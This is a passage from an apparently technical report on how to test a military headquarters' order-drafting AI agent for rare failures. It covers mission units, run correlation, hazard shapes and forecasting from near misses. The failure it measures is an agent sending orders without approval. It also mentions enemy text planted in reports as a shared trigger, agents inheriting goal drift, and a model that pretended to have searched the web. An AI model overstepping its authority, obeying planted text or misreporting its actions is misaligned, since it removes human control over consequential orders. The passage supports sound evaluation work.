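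|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.40% | 22% |
| 0.258, as in Żatuchin's prompts | 1.1% | 59% |
| 0.5, as estimated for Haiku under attack | 2.2% | 76% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 94% |

The testers cannot choose a row from their own results, because a test without failures contains no information about ρ. They could estimate ρ from something more common, such as milder violations in the same scenarios or the failures of a weaker agent, though rare and serious failures may cluster differently. The last row needs no estimate of ρ, but it assumes that the 30 scenarios are independent draws from the situations the agent will face. Running each scenario another 50 times would not change the 9.5% in that row.

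## The mission as the unit in military testing

The headquarters sets its limit per mission because a commander wants to know whether the next operation will go wrong. US defence testers have long used the same unit, with detailed rules for what counts as a mission and which faults make one fail. But they wrote those rules for engines, radios and missiles, and some don't work for a language model.

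### What a mission contains

Operational testing means testing by real users in realistic conditions. The *Operational Suitability Evaluation Handbook* (2022) is policy for OPTEVFOR, the US Navy's operational test force. In it, a *mission profile* describes a mission that a system must be able to support, including its type, conditions and duration. The *mission essential functions*, the minimum tasks that the system must let its operator perform, vary with the mission. In the handbook's example of a ship, every kind of mission needs the diesel engines, but only one needs the 57 mm gun.

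The mission profile sets the length of a mission, regardless of how long the test runs. If no profile exists, the test team sets the length from the plans for using the system. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance from the Defense Acquisition University, states that tests should stress a system to at least the limits of its profile, and sometimes beyond them. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that the office checks that test plans cover the expected environment and threats, with users carrying out realistic missions.

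A profile for the headquarters agent might specify five episodes of 40 steps over three days. Serving staff officers would give the instructions. Some messages would arrive late or contradict each other, and an enemy would have written a few. If real operations sometimes last eight episodes, some test missions should too.

### Which faults count as mission failures

An *operational mission failure* is a hardware failure or software fault that prevents the system from performing at least one mission essential function. Any lesser fault is a non-critical failure. If the headquarters agent loses its map tool but can still find units' locations in reports, the failure is non-critical. If it can no longer draft orders, that is an operational mission failure.

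Some requirements documents narrow this definition. OPTEVFOR gives examples from actual programmes, including one that counts a repeated fault only the first time and one that allows six hours of downtime per mission. In such cases its testers also count *essential function failures* without these restrictions, and they treat this broader count as the critical measure. Reporting both counts would also help with agents, because counting only first failures would hide the fact that an agent sent unapproved orders throughout a mission.

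Most dispositional failures don't fit the standard definition of a reliability failure. OPTEVFOR compares two missiles that fall into the sea. One missile's navigation software freezes, which is a software fault. The other runs its guidance code as written, but the code wrongly assumes an unguided path after ten seconds. OPTEVFOR counts the second miss against the missile's effectiveness, not its reliability. An agent that sends an unapproved order is more like the second missile, because its software keeps running and it can still perform all its functions. It could send an unapproved order in every mission and still score 100% on the standard measure of reliability.

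OPTEVFOR also excludes failures caused by improper use of the system. For an agent, this rule could exclude cases in which an officer's careless instruction led it to exceed its authority, and the headquarters needs to know about those. A better definition of a failed mission would be any mission in which the agent sends an order without approval, regardless of who prompted it or whether the operation succeeded.

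### Is a restarted agent as good as new?

The Pentagon's "as good as new" assumption means that the time from a repair to the next failure has the same distribution as the time to the first failure. The National Research Council describes an alternative in which replacing one broken part leaves the system "as bad as old". For example, a truck with a new fuel pump still has its old gearbox, so its failure rate may keep rising with age.

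The obvious repair for an agent is to end the run and start another with an empty context. In one respect this works better than any repair to a truck, because the model doesn't wear out. But the new run can still read the old run's notes and files. Other agents may still have information from the old run, and officers may have got used to approving the agent's drafts without reading them. If a misleading sentence in a shared file caused the failure, the restarted agent will read the same sentence and be as likely to fail as it was before the restart.

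Clearing the context returns an agent to its starting state only if nothing else that affects its behaviour carries over. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' email assistants, for example, failures increased as the assistants' memories filled. Testers should restore the whole environment between test missions, including files, memory and the other agents. Within a mission, they should clear only what the real headquarters would clear.

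Testers would find it hard to confirm the assumption from failure counts alone. The National Research Council notes that the time available on one test article often covers only a few of its required lifetimes, and sometimes less than one. An agent that just meets the headquarters' limit fails about once in 20,000 steps, so even 300 test missions would cover only three such lifetimes and produce about three failures. That is too few to tell whether restarted runs fail more often than fresh ones. A better test would present the same unsigned order many times to a fresh agent and many times to a restarted one.

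Engineers may also respond to a failure by changing the agent's instructions or replacing the model. This produces a different system, and the earlier missions without failures are only indirect evidence about it.

### What the Department's guidance covers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, and the Department plans to update it when test procedures for such systems mature.

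Much of the manual would still be useful to the headquarters. Test planners must begin with a mission-based risk assessment and explain how they will tailor further metrics to "mission needs". Testers must evaluate the model together with its users and the rest of the system. They must also measure how often the system "performed unintended tasks", which comes close to counting dispositional failures.

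Two later Department of Defense guidebooks do not fill this gap. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), for testers who work on a system during its development, describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy" and defers the emerging issues to future releases. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends testing in full missions, but it covers systems that act physically and excludes decision aids that do not. None of the three documents therefore provides a test procedure specific to an agent that drafts orders in a headquarters.

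In March 2026, DOT&E announced that it and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals, but none of its seven priorities for the following year is a procedure for testing generative AI. The newest guidance, which Harper (2026) describes in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took effect on 8 September. It covers the use of AI to develop software, not the testing of agents that take part in missions.

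These models came into wide use before test procedures for them were ready. By July 2026 the Department's generative AI portal had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

### When several agents share a mission

Some military units plan to use whole teams of agents. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (October 2026) reported that an Army task force had "mapped out" a complete Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts.

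With a team, it is often unclear which agent failed. Suppose that one agent summarises an order and omits that it still needs a signature, a second sends the order, and an officer who saw the summary raises no objection. The headquarters can count one failed mission without deciding who was to blame, but to fix the problem it has to know what each of them contributed. The failure rate also depends on the unit. If four agents take part in each mission and one mission in 100 fails because of one agent, the rate is 1% per mission but 0.25% per agent per mission.

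Engineers have standard formulas for calculating a system's reliability from its parts when the parts fail independently. If the failure of any one part makes the system fail, the system's chance of success is the product of the parts' chances of success. If the system fails only when every part fails, its chance of failure is the product of the parts' chances of failure. Four agents that each cause 0.25% of missions to fail would together cause 1.0% to fail. If two checking agents each miss 5% of unapproved orders, and an order goes out only when both miss it, 0.25% get through.

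OPTEVFOR attaches two conditions to these calculations that agents may not meet. One is that the parts are as reliable inside the system as when tested alone. An agent that checks every order carefully when working alone might check less if it expects another agent to check. It might also adopt another agent's mistakes, as some models in Menon and colleagues' experiments did when they took over a run in which a weaker agent had already drifted from its goal. Measuring each agent alone could therefore underestimate how often the team fails. The Department of Defense manual tells test planners to consider the combined outcomes of a system's models as well as each model. The headquarters could also record in the mission profile who is responsible for checking what.

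OPTEVFOR's other condition is that the parts fail independently. Two checking agents that run the same model may well overlook the same cleverly worded order. In the worst case, both miss the same 5%, and the second check adds nothing.

### Orders that last the whole mission

Episodes in a mission also share instructions. Suppose that in the first episode an officer tells the agent that resupply orders may go out unsigned that day. Later episodes begin with an empty context, but the instruction is still in the agent's files. If the agent wrongly applies the exception to other orders, it may therefore do so in every later episode.

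Such sharing can raise or lower the mission failure rate. If episodes fail independently at a rate of 0.2%, about 1% of five-episode missions fail. If an agent that fails in one episode always fails in all five, only 0.2% of missions fail. But accumulated notes can raise the risk in later episodes, as they did for the email assistants, and then more than 1% of missions may fail. Testers can't tell from separate episodes which effect is stronger, so they have to run some complete missions.

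### One trigger, many failed missions

If every headquarters runs the same version of a model, one weakness can affect all of them at once. An enemy might trigger it by inserting a sentence into a report that every headquarters receives, or a software update might trigger it by changing how an approval appears on screen. Trucks of the same design can also share a defect, but they usually break down at different times.

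A failure rate per mission doesn't show the risk of many missions failing together. If an army runs 100 missions a month and 1% of all missions fail, the failures could be independent, or a trigger could be present in one month out of 100 and cause every mission that month to fail.

| | Independent failures | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of missions that fail | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that at least 10 of a month's 100 missions fail | Less than 1 in a million | 1% |
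| Chance that 300 test missions in one month include a failure | 95% | 1% |

The last row matters most to testers. When missions share a trigger, 300 missions under one month's conditions amount to a single trial. Testers who waited for the trigger to appear would have to run missions in 299 different months, or about 25 years, to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A real trigger would probably affect only some missions, but a milder form of the problem would remain.

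Testers can look for triggers instead of waiting for them. In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense warns that a small change in a model's input can sharply change its output, so dangerous inputs may lie between the conditions in a test plan. It therefore advises testers to assess average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, it suggests "red-teaming", in which testers choose each attack based on the previous results. Red-teaming can show that a trigger exists, but not how often it will occur in real missions.

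The damage also depends on how quickly someone notices the failure. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to support monitoring after a system enters service, including automated alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version. If the headquarters could detect a shared failure and switch models within a day, a trigger might spoil a few missions instead of a month's worth. Using different models in different headquarters would also limit the damage, but the army would have to test each one.

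### The case for and against the mission as the unit

The main argument for using the mission as the unit is that commanders need to know how likely a system is to complete one. In an example from OPTEVFOR, a system that averages 25 hours between mission failures has only a 67% chance of completing a 10-hour mission without one. OPTEVFOR asks its testers to judge whether such a figure is good enough for the mission, even when the system has met its formal requirement.

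A complete mission can also reveal failures that no shorter test would show, such as the truck requests that break the limit only when added together. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems adds that mission tests reveal problems in working with other systems and show the combined effect of several threats. Testers therefore have good reason to run some complete missions, even if they cannot run enough to estimate the rate of a rare failure.

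The arguments against using the mission as the unit are mostly practical. A direct test of the headquarters' limit takes 299 clean missions. At three days each, one group of officers would need almost two and a half years without a break. Several simulated missions could run at once if a language model played the officers, but then the test would depend on how well the model imitated them.

Testers already struggle to get enough evidence about conventional systems. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E judged the testing in 26 system evaluations and found it adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Reasons for the lower ratings included too little data and a lack of realistic conditions. DOT&E considers live testing in every combat scenario "simply not feasible" and wants more use of simulation, but only if testers check the simulations against physical tests. That year it rejected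 one test plan and one broader test strategy because they lacked the resources for such checks.

Missions also differ, so OPTEVFOR encourages testers to report reliability separately for each kind, which takes much more data. If the headquarters has 300 clean missions spread evenly over five kinds of operation, the upper bound is 1.0% for the mixture but 4.9% for each kind. The pooled figure applies only if future operations have the same mix, and wars often change the mix. Similarly, the National Research Council says that equipment has no "single true mean time between failures" because reliability depends on the conditions of use.

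A new model may also replace the old one before testers have finished. The autonomous systems guidebook warns that it is hard to settle early how a fast-developing technology will be used, and without that decision testers have no stable mission profile to test against.

The boundary of a mission is also partly a choice. If the headquarters calls each day's work a mission, a failure limit of 1% per mission allows a 6.8% chance of at least one failure over a week, assuming the days are independent. If it calls the whole week one mission, the same limit is about seven times as strict. OPTEVFOR therefore requires testers who measure reliability per mission to define in the test plan when a mission begins and ends.

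## Planning how many episodes to test and how long to run them

The testers at the headquarters know what a failed mission is and how long a mission lasts, but they still have to choose how many runs to make and how long each should be. Both choices depend on assumptions that they cannot check with a test that finds no failures.

### From a claim to a number of episodes

A plan can follow six steps:

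1. State the claim and its unit. The headquarters wants to say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of missions include an order sent without approval.
2. Take the lengths of the test runs from records of expected use.
3. Choose the failure threshold and the rule for passing. If a mission's five episodes fail independently, 1% per mission is about 0.2% per episode. The simplest rule is that no test episode may fail.
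4. Assume a shape for the hazard and a correlation, ρ, between runs of one scenario.
5. Calculate the number of episodes. With a constant hazard and ρ = 0, it is 3/0.002, or about 1,500.
6. Change the assumptions and see how far the number moves.

Testers need to know how episode lengths vary as well as their average. The example has so far assumed that every episode lasts 40 steps. Suppose the records show instead that 80% of episodes last 20 steps and 20% last 120, which also averages 40. If the hazard rises steadily from the first step, the risk over an episode grows with the square of its length. The average squared length is 3,200 for the real episodes and 1,600 for 40-step test episodes, so the real ones fail twice as often. Testers can avoid this error by choosing scenarios whose lengths follow the distribution in the records.

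The table shows how the number of clean episodes depends on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard, independent runs, perfect judge | 1,500 |
| As above, but the judge misses 20% of failing episodes | 1,900 |
| As above, but ρ = 0.2 with nine runs of each scenario, and a perfect judge | 2,650 |
| Rising hazard, real lengths mixed as described, every test episode 40 steps long | 3,000 |
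| All three problems at once | 6,600 |

The second and third rows change one assumption each. The 2,650 comes from the beta-binomial model of clustered failures.

### How length enters the calculation

The *cumulative hazard* of an episode is the sum of its hazards over all its steps. Under the Weibull curve from the dispute over METR's data, an episode of L steps has

H(L) = (L/s)^k

P(at least one failure in L steps) = 1 − exp(−H(L))

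Making an episode ten times as long therefore multiplies its cumulative hazard by 10^k. Suppose the testers have run 1,500 episodes of 40 steps without a failure, so H(40) is at most about 0.002, and headquarters now wants to let the agent work for 400 steps at a time.

| Hazard during an episode | k | 95% bound for a 400-step episode | Clean 40-step episodes needed to bring that bound to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
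| Falls | 0.5 | 0.6% | 470 |
| Constant | 1 | 2.0% | 1,480 |
| Rises | 2 | 18% | 14,800 |

The same clean record gives bounds that differ by a factor of almost 30, depending on k. Testing at full length removes this dependence, because 149 clean episodes of 400 steps give a bound of 2% however the hazard changes during an episode. These episodes take 59,600 steps in total, about as many as the original test.

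Engineers use the same formula to trade the number of test units against testing time. ReliaSoft's *Parametric Binomial Reliability Demonstration Test* gives an example in which 15 units must demonstrate 97% reliability at 1,000 hours, with 50% confidence and no failures. The example assumes a k of 2, so each unit must run for 1,232 hours. The formula gives 1,517 hours for a k of 1 and about 2,300 hours for a k of 0.5.

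The engineers must justify their choice of k. An engineering standard listed by GlobalSpec requires users to know k from experience with the product or estimate it from past data, but there is little past data on a new language model. The evidence from METR's tests leaves k uncertain even for failures of skill. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that an agent's hazard can also depend on the task, what has already happened in the run and the controls in force.

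A test with no failures gives no information about k, but testers could try to estimate k from a weaker agent that fails more often. Suppose they record 20 first failures in 40-step episodes and their best estimate of k is 1. The 95% interval would run from about 0.6 to 1.5, so going from 40 to 400 steps could multiply the cumulative hazard by anything from 4 to 30. This also assumes that the weaker agent's k applies to the stronger one and that k stays the same up to step 400. The second assumption would be false if the agent lost a safety rule from its history before then.

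An error in k matters less when every unit runs until it fails. Samaniego and Chong report that a rising hazard then makes a test less likely to accept systems with the unacceptable mean life. The large errors they describe came from tests that stopped early. An agent test in which every episode ends without a failure is an extreme case of stopping early, so short episodes can replace long ones only if k is known.

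### Three ways to spend 60,000 steps

The headquarters could spend about 60,000 steps on 60,000 single prompts, 1,500 separate episodes of 40 steps, or 300 complete missions. The table shows the chance that each design would reveal at least one failure in an agent that fails in about 1% of missions, if all runs are independent and the judge is perfect.

| When the agent fails | Single prompts | Separate episodes | Missions |
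|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often at every step | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Only in the second half of an episode | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| Only in a mission's fifth episode, because of what the earlier ones left in its files | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Only when its requests over several episodes add up to more than it may order | 0% | 0% | 95% |

Single prompts let testers cover more mission briefings. Suppose the agent misbehaves at its first step in response to one briefing in 1,000. If every run starts with a new briefing, 60,000 prompts are almost certain to reveal this, while 1,500 episodes have a 78% chance and 300 missions have a 26% chance. A trigger this rare would not breach the 1% limit by itself, but the testers would still want to know about it. Single prompts also let them compare versions of the instructions with little compute before a longer test.

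The 1,500 separate episodes support a 1% bound per mission only if nothing carries over between episodes. Running the 300 missions avoids this assumption but takes much longer.

A mixed design keeps most of the evidence. Testers could run 1,250 separate episodes and 50 complete missions, also for a total of 60,000 steps. All 1,500 episodes, including those within the missions, would count towards the bound per episode. The 50 missions would give a weak bound of 5.8% on failures that need a whole mission to develop, but they could reveal a common failure of that kind, which separate episodes could not.

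Running a long episode costs more than running the same number of steps as single prompts, because an agent's program normally sends the model the whole history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 820,000 tokens over a 40-step episode, compared with 40,000 over 40 single prompts of 1,000 tokens each. Discounts for recently processed text narrow this gap but do not close it.

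### How many times to run each scenario

Writing a scenario for the headquarters takes an expert's time, while running it again costs only computing. If testers want the most precise average failure rate for their money, the best number of runs per scenario is

m = √[(cost of a new scenario / cost of a run) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a new scenario costs as much as 20 runs and ρ is 0.2, m is √80, or about 9. A budget that pays for 30 scenarios with 50 runs each could instead pay for 72 scenarios with nine runs each. The second plan has only 648 runs instead of 1,500, but it gives about as much information as 250 independent runs, compared with about 140 for the first.

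Medical researchers use this formula to choose the number of patients per clinic or measurements per patient. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives an example in which a subject costs 60 units and a measurement 10. The formula gives 3.74 measurements per subject. The total cost is 8,640 units for three measurements, 8,400 for four and 8,580 for five, so a small error in m adds little to the cost.

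The rule minimises the variance of an average, but the headquarters hopes to see no failures at all. Under the beta-binomial model, about 17 runs per scenario is best for a zero-failure test in this example. Nine runs per scenario would give about 8% less evidence for the same money.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derived the same rule for language models and measured the correlation, ρ, that it requires. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. The median ρ was 0.74, so a model that solved a problem once usually solved it again. Even an unlimited number of reruns would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. At that correlation, a second run is worthwhile only when a new problem takes more resources than about 3.5 runs.

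Agents that search for information gave a similar answer. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, compared two ways for an agent to search the web before answering a question. They spent about 34 million tokens on each of three designs:

| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
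| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

Using more questions gave the most precise comparison. The questions came from existing collections, so adding one required little beyond the tokens to run it. Testers who must write their own scenarios have more reason to run each one several times.

The two studies differ on how large a pilot must be to estimate ρ. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough. When Ning and colleagues increased the number of searches per question from two to five, the share of variation they attributed to the questions fell from 69.5% to 31.6%. A pilot of two runs would be risky for the headquarters agent, because it is more like the searching agent, whose runs can diverge at every step, than like a model that writes one program. Neither study concerns rare failures, for which a small pilot may show no variation.

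Setting the temperature to zero may not reduce the number of runs testers need. When Ning and colleagues did this for the final answers, repeated answers disagreed 3.4% of the time instead of 14.3%, but the comparison became no more precise. Miller advises against the practice because it changes the behaviour testers are measuring.

### Allowing some failures

A rule that allows no failures protects the headquarters but rejects many good agents. Defence testers call the chance of accepting a bad system the *consumer's risk* and the chance of rejecting a good one the *producer's risk*. Under each rule in the table, an agent that fails in exactly 1% of missions has a 5% chance of passing.

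| Failures allowed | Missions needed | Chance of rejecting an agent that fails in 0.5% of missions | Chance of rejecting an agent that fails in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 78% | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 68% | 8% |
| 3 | 773 | 54% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 43% | 0.1% |

An agent that fails half as often as the limit allows will probably still not pass the zero-failure test. Allowing some failures raises its chance of passing only slowly, and the test soon needs too many missions to be practical. To have a 90% chance of passing the zero-failure test, an agent would need to fail in only about 0.035% of missions, a rate nearly 30 times lower than the limit.

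DOT&E tells testers to plot the chance of passing against the true reliability (an operating characteristic curve) and to mark the consumer's and producer's risks on it. It sets no default level for either risk, so each programme has to justify its own. In one of its examples, a test that allows one failure takes 7,780 miles, with a consumer's risk of 10% and a producer's risk of 58%. Allowing five failures takes 18,550 miles and still leaves a producer's risk of 32%.

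The same guidance describes a way to shorten the test. Testers can use Bayesian methods to combine the new results with earlier evidence, starting from a stated belief about the system's reliability. The five-failure test then takes 8,580 miles, with a producer's risk of 5%. This shorter test is justified only if the earlier evidence is relevant, and DOT&E warns against pooling data from different tests into one average. At the headquarters, the earlier evidence might concern a previous model or tests with shorter episodes, so using it would again require an assumption about k or about how similar the models are.

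If the agent sends one unapproved order in 473 missions, the result meets the headquarters' statistical limit, but officers should still read the transcript of that serious failure before they accept the agent. The failure may be easy to provoke deliberately, a concern that does not arise when counting breakdowns over miles.

### Stopping at the first failure

Testers can end an episode as soon as the agent fails and still measure the rate of first failures, but they will not learn whether the agent would have repeated the act, reported it or tried to undo it. Stopping early saves very few steps if the agent rarely fails. If 0.2% of 40-step episodes fail, halfway through on average, stopping them at the failure saves about one step in 1,000.

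Ending the whole test at the first failure saves much more, because one failure already decides the result under the zero-failure rule. But the shortened test gives a poor estimate of the failure rate. If the true rate is 0.2% per episode, and testers repeatedly run until the first failure and divide one by the number of episodes, their estimates will average about 1.2%, because a few early failures give very high estimates.

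After a failed test, engineers will probably adjust the instructions and test again, which creates a larger risk. If the change makes no real difference, an agent at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each attempt and a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. The testers should therefore report the failed attempts as well as the successful one. If they reuse the same scenarios, they also risk passing an agent that has improved only on those scenarios.

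### Starting from saved contexts

Running an agent from the start to step 35 takes 35 steps. If testers save the context and the state of the tools from earlier runs, each trial at step 35 takes one step, so 3,000 trials take 3,000 steps instead of 105,000. If they ran trials from 3,000 different contexts and saw no failures, the upper bound on the hazard at that step would be 0.1%. To get a failure rate for whole episodes, they would have to sample contexts from every part of the episode and combine the hazards.

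Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested this approach at scale in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next response. They sampled messages instead of conversations, so long conversations contributed more and the result is a rate per response. For most categories of misbehaviour, the forecast rate was within a factor of two to five of the rate after release.

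The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a behaviour in which the model sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later observed 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real product, and estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold if the two had matched perfectly. For GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though it did better for most behaviours whose rates had changed substantially.

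In preliminary experiments on chat, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns. Agents are harder to simulate, because a saved transcript does not contain the files and databases that the next tool call will change. For coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers had another language model simulate the tools, with access to the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool calls and read-only network services. A judge model asked to pick the real session from a pair then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those resources, the judge chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

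A saved context includes the decisions of the agent that produced it. A new agent that continues from it may inherit the earlier agent's drift, as happened in the share-trading experiments, or may appear safer because the earlier agent was careful. Contexts from older runs also cannot include situations that only the new agent would create, such as a twentieth attempt to get past a restriction when the old agent gave up after two. Sampling 100 responses from each of 30 contexts produces clustered data, just as running 30 scenarios 100 times each does.

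Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear among 1 million simulated ones. They suggest oversampling risky contexts and correcting for it afterwards. This works only if the testers can recognise the risky contexts.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

A zero-failure test treats a prompt that almost produced a failure like one that never could. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the near misses to forecast failures that a test was too small to show. Their method has four steps:

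1. For each test query, estimate the *elicitation probability*, p, the chance that the model's response shows the harmful behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

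Suppose a test finds that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. On the converted scale, the score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in queries. Testers can extend this line to predict, without having seen a failure, that one query in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 0.56%, and one in 100,000 at least 2.1%.

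The main experiments used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 86% of the time. Across all settings, forecasts of the riskiest query's risk were too low 34% of the time. A separate experiment on power-seeking and similar actions also gave accurate forecasts, but it used multiple-choice questions, and the researchers warn that a model's answers to these may not reflect what it does elsewhere.

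Their forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. They expect the line to extend further, but did not check because that would have taken millions or billions of queries. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the results do not cover users who change their requests in response to the model.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how the second limitation can matter. If a rare kind of query is dangerous and the test happens to contain none, the line describes only the safe kinds. They tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. For all 11 models, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low. Their remedy is to train the model until its own risks follow a straight line. This changes the agent, so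 it doesn't help the headquarters test the one it has.

The mathematics allows units other than a query. Schwarzer and Niekum also applied it to a small simulated agent that moves through a grid to a goal while avoiding traps, and their unit was one complete episode on one layout. The agent's score was the reward it lost compared with the best possible route, so every episode gave a graded result. In a variant of their training method, they estimated the score using between one and sixteen runs per layout, and forecasts improved at every number of runs.

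An unapproved order either goes out or does not, so testers would have to estimate its probability by running each scenario many times. With 1,000 scenarios, 100 runs of each and 40 steps per run, the test would take 4 million steps, about 67 times the headquarters' budget. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping sampling early for queries that are clearly not among the riskiest, which would reduce the total. But each scenario still needs enough runs to produce some failures, and an agent that fails in 0.2% of episodes may produce none in most scenarios.

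The testers could use the method with less compute by saving the context at the moment when an unsigned order is ready, sampling many next responses from it and treating each saved context as a query. The forecast would then be for the riskiest of a larger number of opportunities. They would still need to know how often opportunities arise, and the saved contexts would bring the problems described above. In either form, the method extrapolates to more situations of the same kind but not to longer ones, so a forecast from 40-step episodes gives no information about step 400.

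Another way to measure rare failures is to make them more common and then correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful responses more often. The weight of each response is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so responses that the alteration made more likely count for less. With 500 samples, this can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures. The estimate is for one query at a time. In a long episode, the weights from every step multiply, so a few runs could dominate the result.

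### What a test report should state

Readers often need a rate in a different unit from the one a test report gives. They can convert it if the report includes the following:

- The act that counts as a failure, whether attempts count, and whether repeated failures in one episode count again.
- The unit of the claim, and when that unit begins and ends.
- The numbers of scenarios, episodes, steps and complete missions, with the number of failures at each level.
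- The number of runs of each scenario, and any estimate of ρ. Zhou and colleagues recommend publishing the correlation with the score, and Miller recommends giving the number of groups next to the number of questions.
- The distribution of episode lengths, and how many episodes ended in success, refusal, breakdown or at the step limit.
- The step of every first failure.
- The number of opportunities to fail, and how many episodes reached one.
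- The starting state of each run, including any memory or saved context and the model that produced it.
- The judge's error rates on whole episodes of the relevant length.
- The rule for ending the test, and the results of any earlier attempts.
- The k and ρ behind any conversion, with the result under other plausible values.

Testers could publish most of this as one table with a row for each episode, giving its scenario, mission, length, reason for ending, opportunities and first failure. Readers could then calculate the hazard for each part of an episode, group the episodes by scenario or add them up by mission. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that the statistical tools for such data exist, but that the records they need, with one outcome for each attempt, are seldom available. A table of the headquarters' 1,500 episodes would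 fit in an ordinary spreadsheet.
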